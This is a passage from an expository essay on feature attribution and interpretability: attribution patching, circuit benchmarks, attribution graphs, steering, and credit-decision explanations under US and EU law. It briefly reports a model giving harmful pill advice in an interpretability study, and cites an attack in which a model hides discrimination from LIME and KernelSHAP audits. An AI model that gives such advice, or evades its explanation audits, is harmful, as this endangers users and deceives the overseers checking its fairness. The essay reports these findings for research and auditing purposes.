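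Cancelling effects can also hide an important part of the model. Suppose patching a neuron lowers the output by 5 directly and raises it by 4.5 through a later layer, for a true change of −0.5. If the gradient overestimates the second effect by 10%, the estimated change is −5 + 4.95 = −0.05, so a 10% error in one effect causes a 90% error in the total.

Misses like these matter more than false alarms. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of such methods, researchers often rank connections by estimated effect and then confirm the top ones by patching. This exposes connections with inflated scores, but nobody checks those ranked near the bottom.

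### Correcting the estimate

Kramár and colleagues' improved method, AtP\*, has one remedy for each failure. For saturation, it recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. In the example, this gives −0.878. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute results. If the neuron in the example sits in a 12-layer model and only one later layer carries the opposing effect, the average comes to 0.5 instead of 0.05. (The exact match with the true size is luck.)

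They tested this on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, counting the runs needed to find and confirm the most important parts. Plain attribution patching needed fewer runs than the other shortcuts they tried, and the remedies reduced the number further in many settings. The attention remedy accounted for most of the improvement on the city prompt. The cancellation remedy corrected the estimates for three badly underrated neurons. Two of them had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects, as expected if indirect effects cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancelling there must have been between indirect routes. The cancellation remedy was less useful when results were averaged over many prompts.

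Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a, the estimate for a single activation becomes

δ · M′(a) + ½ · δ² · M″(a)

M″ is the curvature of the whole calculation from that activation to the output. The curvature of a neuron's own response function is a poor substitute. The two curvatures had a correlation of only 0.04, and correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. The comparison did not include AtP\*, and this result doesn't contradict AtP\*'s attention remedy, which recomputes a saturating step exactly.

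In the saturated example, the extra term only improves the estimate from −0.02 to −0.10, when the true value is −0.878. Splitting the path into five steps and correcting each one gives −0.92. A high ratio of the extra term to the original estimate suggests that the estimate may be unreliable. Zhang and Wang treat any ratio above 0.3 as suspect, and here it is about 4. On one Pythia model, that threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the parts it flagged were that far off.

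They measured errors on the five most important parts, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the Mary and John task | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, the Mary and John task | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The gain is large on the first task and small on the second. In the third row, a single correction overshoots badly. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, an attention head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching. The correction raised it to 12th.

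### When later parts compensate

Even exact patching can make an important part look unimportant, because other parts may compensate for it. In GPT-2 small, heads called name movers copy "Mary" to the output. When researchers disable them, backup heads that had contributed little copy the name instead.

Suppose a name mover head adds 3 to the logit for "Mary", and its backup adds 2.5 when the name mover is missing. The name mover's direct contribution of 3 helps explain what produced this output. But removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.5, which is the number that matters to somebody who wants to delete it.

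In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured how far compensation distorts a ranking. With ordinary patching, the name movers scored 0.14 and the backups 0.74. They then patched the same parts while holding randomly chosen later parts at their original activations, so that those later parts couldn't compensate. The name movers now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. This is strong evidence that a part can contribute on a prompt even if its patching score is low.

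Compensation can also occur without backup heads. Language models repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size, so removing one part makes the others larger. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) describes a third kind of compensation, which occurs inside a single attention head. Suppose the head gives a weight of 0.5 to each of two tokens that carry the value 1, and almost no weight to a third that carries 0. Its output is 1. Suppressing either of the first two tokens moves its weight to the other, and the output is still 1. The output falls to 0 only if both are suppressed. The gradient is also close to zero, so neither token appears to matter, whether measured by sensitivity or by removing one token at a time. Edin and colleagues found such cases in every input they examined.

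Their method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), flattens the attention weights during the backward pass, so the gradient approximates the effect of suppressing several tokens together. They concede that this is the right quantity only when a change would affect all of those tokens.

Measuring only direct effects on the output could avoid compensation, but Kramár and colleagues point out that this would miss any part whose role is to supply information to other parts, such as one that detects a repeated name.

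### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A *circuit* is a set of parts and connections that carries out a task. Researchers usually find one by scoring the connections. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced *edge attribution patching*, which multiplies the change in the sending part's activation between two prompts by the gradient at the receiving part. A later version, *edge attribution patching with integrated gradients*, averages that gradient over several points between the two prompts, usually five, to reduce the error from saturation.

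The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues compares such methods on four tasks and four main language models. It keeps the highest-scoring connections, patches all the others with activations from the second prompt, and calculates

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

where m is the lead of the right answer's logit over the other prompt's answer. A circuit that behaves exactly like the model has a faithfulness of 1. The benchmark repeats this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and reports two numbers. The *performance ratio* is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The *model distance* is the area between the curve and 1, where lower is better.

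In the original comparison, the Integrated Gradients version did best overall. On the Mary and John task with the small model Qwen-2.5, its model distance was 0.02, against 0.15 for plain edge attribution patching. Exact patching scored 0.49, worse than both estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Exact patching was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples. It also measures connections one at a time, whereas the benchmark removes many together, so accurate scores for individual connections can still produce a poor circuit.

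Later methods raised the performance ratio a great deal:

- GIM averaged 2.13, against 1.56 for the Integrated Gradients version and 0.93 for plain edge attribution patching. Its model distance was about the same as that of the Integrated Gradients version.
- Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the scores of four methods and raised the ratio from 1.59 to 1.83 on three model-task pairs. The average model distance stayed at 0.03.
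- Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reached 5.6 on the leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. Their method learns a ranking directly, by keeping a random number of parts at each training step and adjusting the ranking so that the model still gives the right answer.

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a performance ratio of 1. A ratio of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out parts that oppose that answer. This supports the claim that Matryoshka attribution finds the parts that favour the answer, but not that its circuits reproduce the model's behaviour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a measure that counts correct answers and gives small circuits more weight. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, which learns from sets of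 parts patched together, did better than the released Matryoshka circuits on model distance.

Gradient-based scores also seem less reliable for very small circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared them with a slower search that removes connections by exact patching. For the four larger models in the study, the circuits found by the search kept 79–99% of the full model's accuracy. At the size the search had chosen, circuits selected with the Integrated Gradients version of the scores kept 2–15%.

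### Attribution graphs

Patching and its estimates compare two prompts. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced *attribution graphs*, which trace the calculation on a single prompt through learned features. A line from one learned feature to another shows

contribution = activation of the source × connection weight

The researchers get fixed weights by holding the attention weights and the rescaling at their values for that prompt. This makes the remaining steps between two learned features linear, so the calculation is the same as the investor's, weight × amount with a baseline of zero.

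Suppose a learned feature that promotes the word "Austin" has connections from two others, with imaginary numbers:

| Source | Connection weight | Activation and contribution, Dallas prompt | Activation and contribution, football prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 0.5 | 4, contributes 2 | 1, contributes 0.5 |
| "University of Texas" | 2 | 0, contributes 0 | 3, contributes 6 |

"University of Texas" has the stronger connection on both prompts, but it is inactive on the Dallas prompt and contributes nothing there. A reader who saw only the weights would attribute most of the answer to it, but might think the model had no link between the university and Austin after seeing only the Dallas graph.

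The weights describe what the model could do on many prompts, and the contributions describe what it did on one. However, only direct connections have the same weight on every prompt, because the weight of a connection through an attention head depends on where the head attends.

The zero baseline also hides the effect of a feature's absence. With the football prompt as the baseline, "University of Texas" contributes −6 on the Dallas prompt, because "Austin" loses the support it had on the football prompt. The graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show this contribution, but patching between the two prompts could detect it.

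### Summarising contributions with ADAG

A graph for one prompt can contain hundreds of parts, and people have usually grouped and labelled them by hand. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this. It uses neurons instead of learned features, following *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), which found that neuron circuits can be about as small as circuits of learned features.

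ADAG first scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the sum of the five highest logits, and drops neurons that score below 0.5% of that sum. It modifies the backward pass much as layer-wise relevance propagation does, and halves the gradient at multiplications so that products don't count twice. It then gives each remaining neuron an *attribution profile*, which lists how much each input token contributed to the neuron and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. ADAG groups neurons with similar profiles and has a language model describe each group.

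They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model answered "Austin" with 96.5% probability. Setting the group labelled "capital city first token" to zero changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%. Removing the group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Both results support the labels, because removing each group disrupted the step its label describes. Removing most of the other groups had little effect, which could mean that they mattered little or that other neurons compensated.

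A second test used a prompt that sometimes gets the same model to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. Arora and colleagues calculated each group's contribution on about 150 variants of the prompt and correlated it with how often the variant produced harmful advice. They then set each group to zero, or doubled it, on the original prompt, where 28% of answers were harmful:

| Group | Correlation with harmful advice | Harmful answers at zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
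|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as their correlations suggest. The third does the opposite, since removing it eliminated harmful answers. Removing the fourth led to more harmful answers, and so did doubling it. Contributions are therefore useful for finding groups worth testing, but testing is still necessary to learn what changing a group will do.

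### Active features and steering features

*Steering* a model means amplifying a learned feature to push the output towards a concept. People often choose a feature that is active on texts about that concept, but activity is only the first factor in a contribution. A feature can be very active and barely influence the output, or be inactive and influence it a lot when amplified.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the two properties separately in the language model Gemma 2. For each learned feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction in the network points to most strongly. A feature's *input score* is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. Its *output score* is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability and rank of the listed tokens.

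Features with high input scores were mostly in early layers, and features with high output scores were mostly in late layers. Few features scored high on both. One early feature was active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it had no useful effect, and with enough amplification the text broke down into repetitions of "school". A late feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

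Choosing features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text. That test is partly circular, because the output score already measures whether amplification promotes those tokens. A better test is AxBench, a separate steering benchmark that also grades fluency and whether the text follows instructions:

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Earlier published score | Arad and colleagues, all features | Arad and colleagues, high output scores only |
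|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.191 | 0.293 | 0.546 |
| 31 | 0.140 | 0.387 | 0.470 |

They report a gain of two to three times over the earlier published scores. Compared with their own run without the filter, the gain is about 1.9 times in layer 20 and 1.2 times in layer 31. The filter helps, but part of the reported gain comes from other differences between their experiment and the earlier one.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about choosing features by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour, a more careful way of choosing by activity. Across several tasks and steering methods, the features with the highest correlations were not the best set for producing the behaviour. An output score is closer to what steering requires, but it comes from one large amplification on a neutral prompt. It is therefore not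 a local sensitivity and may not predict the effect of a small change on another text.

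## What each kind of score lets a person conclude

Suppose a lender scores applications with a linear model and approves those that reach 600 points:

score = 550 + 5 · (years of credit history) + 1 · (income in thousands of dollars) − 2 · (card use in %)

Card use is the share of a person's credit-card limit that they currently owe. An applicant with two years of history, an income of $55,000 and card use of 45% gets 550 + 10 + 55 − 90 = 525 points, and the lender turns her down. She wants to know why, and what to change before she applies again.

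An applicant who asks "Why did you refuse me?" needs to know how much each input contributed to the decision, relative to a comparison group such as the applicants who just passed. If she asks "What should I change?", she needs to know the effect of changes she could actually make, say within six months.

| | Credit history | Income | Card use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | +5 per year | +1 per $1,000 | −2 per percentage point |
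| This applicant | 2 years | $55,000 | 45% |
| Average of applicants who just passed | 12 years | $60,000 | 35% |
| Contribution | −50 | −5 | −20 |
| Realistic change in six months | +0.5 years | +$3,000 | −40 points |
| Effect of that change | +2.5 | +3 | +80 |

The applicant's short credit history accounts for 50 of her 75 missing points, but she can only wait for it to lengthen, which adds 2.5 points in six months. Paying her cards down to 5% of the limit would raise her score to 605, and the lender would approve her. Card use accounts for only 20 of the missing points because the people who barely passed also owe quite a lot.

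She can't work out what to change from the weights alone either. Credit history has the largest weight, so it also ranks first by local sensitivity. She has to multiply each sensitivity by a change she can make.

The contributions are more useful for checking the decision. They show that the lender's record of her credit history is the first thing to check. If the record is missing her first account, opened 20 years ago, correcting it adds 90 points and she passes without repaying anything.

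### Reasons for refusal in US law

American lenders have to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the legislative history of the 1976 amendments that introduced this duty. The examples of useful reasons in that history are a short residence in the area, a recent change of job and an over-extended financial situation. All three explain a refusal, but an applicant could set about changing only the last.

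The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements the law through Regulation B. Its official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons when a scoring system made the decision. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for people whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Any method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

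Both calculations give total contributions relative to a mean, and they differ only in the baseline. The table above uses the average of the applicants who just passed. Suppose the average over all applicants is 8 years of credit history, $65,000 of income and 20% card use, which scores 615. Relative to that average, the same applicant's contributions are −30 for credit history, −10 for income and −50 for card use, so card use is now the main reason.

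A notice could list every factor if there were only three, but many scoring systems use far more. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, so the choice of baseline can determine which reasons she reads.

She may also read very little about each factor. According to the CFPB, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A notice can therefore leave out the sign, the size and the comparison group. Our applicant might see only "card use" and not learn that 7.5% would have been low enough.

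The commentary is stricter about accuracy. The reasons must be factors that the system actually scored, even if their relationship to creditworthiness is unclear. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car. This is the right standard for explaining a model. But the two suggested methods assume that each factor has its own score, as in a linear or additive model. If the factors interact, a lender must first decide how to divide their joint effects, and the commentary gives no guidance on that.

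The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective July 21, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* lists the core changes, which concern liability for unintended discriminatory effects, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The commentary still offers both ways of choosing reasons.

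### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

In the leading European case, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, attributes the refusal to an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that her credit standing was insufficient. The full judgment, available on BAILII, an online library of case law, adds that Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

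Equal weights cannot explain the customer's score. If the investor's two weights had both been 5, the contributions would still have been $500,000 and $5,000. To find out what lowered her rating, the customer would have needed the values the company used and something to compare them with. An Austrian court had already found the explanation insufficient, and another court then asked the Court of Justice what the General Data Protection Regulation requires.

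The Court answered that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that, in a case like this one, the Austrian court could accept a statement of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

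A statement of that kind comes close to telling a person what to change. The loan applicant, for example, could be told that card use of 7.5% or less would have got her approved. She could also be told, equally truthfully, that 17 years of credit history would have got her approved, but she can't act on that. The Court offered such statements as one option but did not require them. It also held that the main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, and contributions may be more useful for that.

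An expert appointed by the Austrian court proposed disclosing enough to answer both questions. The list included the customer's data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earn the same value. If she also had an average for comparison, she could work out each factor's contribution from its value. She could use the ranges to see how far a fact about her would have to change before it made any difference. The Court did not prescribe this list.

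### Errors in the data

A list of weights is the same for every applicant, so it can't reveal an error in one application. Suppose a clerk enters our applicant's monthly income, about $4,600, in the field for annual income. Her score falls to about 475, which is low but not absurd. The weights are still 5, 1 and −2, and anyone who reads them as importance will think income is the last thing to check.

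Income's contribution, relative to the applicants who just passed, goes from −5 to about −55. It is now the largest of the three, and an applicant who knows her salary is fairly ordinary has good reason to object.

The opposite mistake would be to enter 55,000 in a field that expects thousands of dollars. Income would contribute almost 55,000 points, even though it has the smallest weight in the model. Somebody would probably notice a score of 55,470 even without an explanation, but many models convert their score into a probability, and 0.9999 looks much less suspicious.

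Contributions only expose errors that move a value away from the baseline. If the clerk types 12 years of credit history, which is the baseline, instead of 2, the contribution is zero. The score is 50 points too high, but nothing in the explanation looks odd.

### Values outside the training data

Suppose an applicant earns $400,000, but nobody in the lender's training data earned more than $150,000. Income contributes 1 × (400 − 60) = 340 points relative to the applicants who barely passed. This contribution shows that income dominates the decision, which the weight alone doesn't show. It doesn't show whether the model should still add a point for every $1,000 at incomes above $150,000.

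The training data can't settle that either. A second model that counts income only up to $150,000 would make the same prediction for every person in the data. For the new applicant, though, income's contribution would be 90 instead of 340, and its local sensitivity would be 0 instead of 1. Each score correctly describes its own model, but choosing between the models requires knowledge about rich borrowers that neither contains. An explanation can, however, show the range of the training data beside the value.

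Explanation tools also run the model on artificial inputs unlike the data it normally sees, and Sarpong and Commey cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits this. A model can discriminate against real applicants but not against the artificial copies that LIME and KernelSHAP generate, and the explanations then make it look fair. If a lender has a reason to hide something, an auditor should also test its model on realistic cases.

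### Features that cancel noise

Even when the data are clean and ordinary, a correct score is not necessarily evidence about the world, because a model can rely heavily on a feature unrelated to what it predicts.

Imagine two microphones. The one near a speaker picks up the voice and the hum of a machine, and the one near the machine picks up only the hum:

x₁ = signal + noise

x₂ = noise

The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the voice perfectly. If the voice is 1 and the noise is 50, the inputs are 51 and 50 and the output is 1. The local sensitivities are 1 and −1, and the contributions relative to zero are 51 and −50. By either score, the microphone at the machine matters about as much as the one near the speaker, even though its recording alone contains no information about the voice.

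Statisticians call x₂ a *suppressor variable*. Haufe and colleagues warned in 2014 that linear models give such variables substantial weights, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pair of formulas to show why the weights are misleading. Multiplying the weights by the input values makes matters worse here, because both contributions grow as the hum gets louder, even though the voice stays the same.

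The model needs x₂ because the hum is informative about the voice only in combination with x₁. If x₁ is known to be 51, learning that x₂ is 50 fixes the voice at 1. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a case of *collider bias*, in which two unrelated causes of the same effect become related once the effect is known. It argues that measuring importance therefore requires causal context, meaning knowledge of which variables influence which.

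SHAP can give quite different scores for this example, depending on how it fills in an absent feature. If it draws the missing value from the dataset without regard to the other feature, and both features average zero, the scores are again 51 and −50. If it uses only values that are likely given the feature that is present, the scores depend on how much the signal and the noise vary. When the signal and the noise are normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 50, the scores are about 0.51 and 0.49. The score for x₂ has changed sign and shrunk a hundredfold, but it is still almost half of the output. Sarpong and Commey warn that reporting "the Shapley value" without naming the version leaves the quantity underdetermined.

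Some researchers conclude that a sound method should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) finds that various popular methods fail this test. It adds that advice about what to change may include a suppressor, even though changing the suppressor does not affect the actual outcome. For example, playing a louder hum into the microphone at the machine lowers the model's output but doesn't change the voice.

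This requirement suits a scientist looking for signs of a disease, but not an engineer. A score of zero for the microphone at the machine would hide the risk that the output jumps from 1 to 51 if that microphone breaks and records zero. The requirement also doesn't suit an auditor who asks whether a model uses an applicant's sex. But a nonzero score for sex would not show that the model treats one sex as a worse risk, since the model may use sex only to remove unwanted variation from another feature.

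Suppressors also occur in images. *Feature salience* (2026) gives the example of a watermark that overlaps the object in a photograph. An ideal classifier would use information about the watermark to subtract its effect. The paper concludes that attributions depend more on how visually striking a structure is than on how useful it is for the task.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related score, which measures how much knowing a feature's value helps to predict the model's output, on average over the data. For one 30-year-old patient, a model trained on diabetes records gave a probability of 0.235. The patient's age raised this probability according to SHAP and lowered it according to the new score. Both can be right, perhaps because 30-year-olds also differ from other patients in ways that the model uses. Rawal and colleagues built test cases in which their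 method, but not SHAP or LIME, ranked predictive features as important and unpredictive ones as unimportant. Their method defines importance as predictiveness, so these cases are weaker evidence that SHAP and LIME are wrong than that they measure something else. The new score still describes the model's outputs, so it would reflect any link that the model has wrongly learned.

### How people read the scores

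There is little direct evidence on whether people take a positive contribution to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. In the closest study, *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) trained a small neural network on six features from the FICO credit data and told participants that it scored applications for a higher credit-card limit.

In interviews, nine people without training in machine learning looked at SHAP scores for an applicant with a score of 31. All nine correctly identified which features had contributed most and in which direction. Four also thought the sign and size of a contribution showed what would happen if the feature changed. One reasoned that three features "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them".

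For the loan applicant, that reasoning leads to one good piece of advice and one bad one. Credit history and card use both have negative contributions, but more years of history would raise her score, while more card use would lower it. People can often guess the direction from common sense, so they may not notice the mistake until they meet a feature like "number of accounts", whose direction isn't obvious.

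The interview participants also made the reverse mistake. They saw curves showing how the applicant's score would change as one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. The steepness of a curve at the applicant's own value is the local sensitivity, but all nine participants used the steepness or shape of the curves to decide which features had contributed most to the present score. Seeing both kinds of explanation side by side did not reliably help. One participant ranked the features from the curves, found that the SHAP scores seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation.

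Xuan and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 316 people, 158 of whom saw SHAP scores. Participants answered ten questions about two new applicants and could choose "cannot tell from this explanation" for any question. The SHAP scores gave enough information to answer four of the questions. The other six asked about the direction of a change, what the applicant should do, and other applicants. The right answer to all six was "cannot tell".

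Some participants saw only the scores, with a brief note on what they meant. A second group first used a chatbot that pointed out when the explanation couldn't answer a question. For a third group, the chatbot also supplied another explanation that could. Nobody had the chatbot during the test.

| What people saw beforehand | Correct on what SHAP scores show | Correct on what they do not show |
|---|---|---|
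| Scores and a brief note | 67.6% | 37% |
| Chatbot that explained the limits | 79.2% | 50% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 80.4% | 73% |

(The last column follows by arithmetic from the overall scores of 49.3%, 61.5% and 76.0%.)

People who saw only the scores wrongly answered nearly two thirds of the questions they should have declined. That figure covers several kinds of unsupported conclusion, so it doesn't give the rate of this mistake alone. People may also be reluctant to choose "cannot tell" in a test. The chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study, which may account for part of their advantage over the first group. Time can't explain much of the gap between the two chatbot groups, because they took about equally long.

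Older studies are consistent with this, though they did not test direction. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) found that people understood what explanations stated but struggled to recognise what they left unspecified, and that explanations that were easy to understand were also easy to over-interpret. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested LIME and SHAP with 20 participants. Fifteen of them said the same one of two cases was easier, and none of those fifteen answered its questions correctly. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) compared real feature scores with placebo explanations in a large experiment. The real scores helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

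This mistake also appears in published applied papers. Sarpong and Commey list three misreadings from such papers, and one is that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. On that reading, one more year of credit history would lower our applicant's prediction by 50 points, when it would actually raise it by 5.

Another of the three is that a feature "caused" the prediction. Their objection holds for claims about the world, but it is a little too broad. Anyone with access to the lender's model can change the length of the history from 2 years to 12, keep the other inputs the same, and see the score rise from 525 to 575. Within the model, the short history caused the score to be 50 points lower than it would have been with a 12-year history.

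### What to put in an explanation

Sarpong and Commey designed their ten-item checklist for researchers who publish feature scores. Three items describe the question: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature and how the scores are displayed, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it represents an absent feature, which path or sample of subsets it uses, which axioms it satisfies, and how much random error its approximations leave. The last three concern evidence: a sanity check, a measure of accuracy or stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

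The sanity check from Adebayo and colleagues tests whether an explanation changes when the trained network's weights are replaced with random numbers, or when the network is trained on shuffled labels. If the heatmap looks much the same, it can't be showing what the network learned. Guided Backpropagation failed both versions of the test.

A reader with all ten checklist items could tell whether a score measures sensitivity or contribution, and could probably reproduce it. But the checklist doesn't require reporting both scores or testing the change a reader has in mind. For people affected by a decision, these two additions matter more than a list of axioms.

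*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old customer. A bank turns her down and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save for two years, assuming that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and that having more than $14,000 won't hurt. Both assumptions can be false if the model is complicated.

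Their remedy is a card on which the provider states how far the advice holds. One example, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, the advice remains valid for any larger amount as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or more dependants might.

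Günther and colleagues also made a card for SHAP scores, using a model that predicts heart disease. Among patients similar to one person, the SHAP value for age rose with age, but when they changed only that person's age, the predicted risk fell. Changing the age had also changed the other features' scores, which the plot for age didn't show. This can't happen in an additive model. For other models, the card adds the largest and smallest changes in prediction that varying age produces among similar patients. If the two are far apart, a doctor knows not to read the plot as a forecast. They suggest that such cards could help companies meet the transparency rules of the EU's AI Act, which will apply to the first large group of high-risk systems from December 2027.

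For the loan applicant, everything she needs fits into one paragraph:

> Your score was 525, and the pass mark is 600. Compared with applicants who just passed, you lost 50 points for a credit history of 2 years (their average is 12), 20 points for card use of 45% (theirs is 35%) and 5 points for an income of $55,000 (theirs is $60,000). Each extra year of history adds 5 points, each extra $1,000 of income adds 1, and each extra percentage point of card use subtracts 2. When we rescored your application with card use of 5% and everything else unchanged, the result was 605. All your figures are within the range of our past applicants. These numbers describe our scoring system and do not show what causes people to miss payments.

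The notice gives her each value, the baseline, both kinds of score and a direct check of a change she could make. A lender with a nonlinear model could use the same format, but the points per year or per percentage point would be accurate only near her current figures. The lender would also have to rerun the model at several levels of card use, because approval at 5% would not guarantee approval at 4%.
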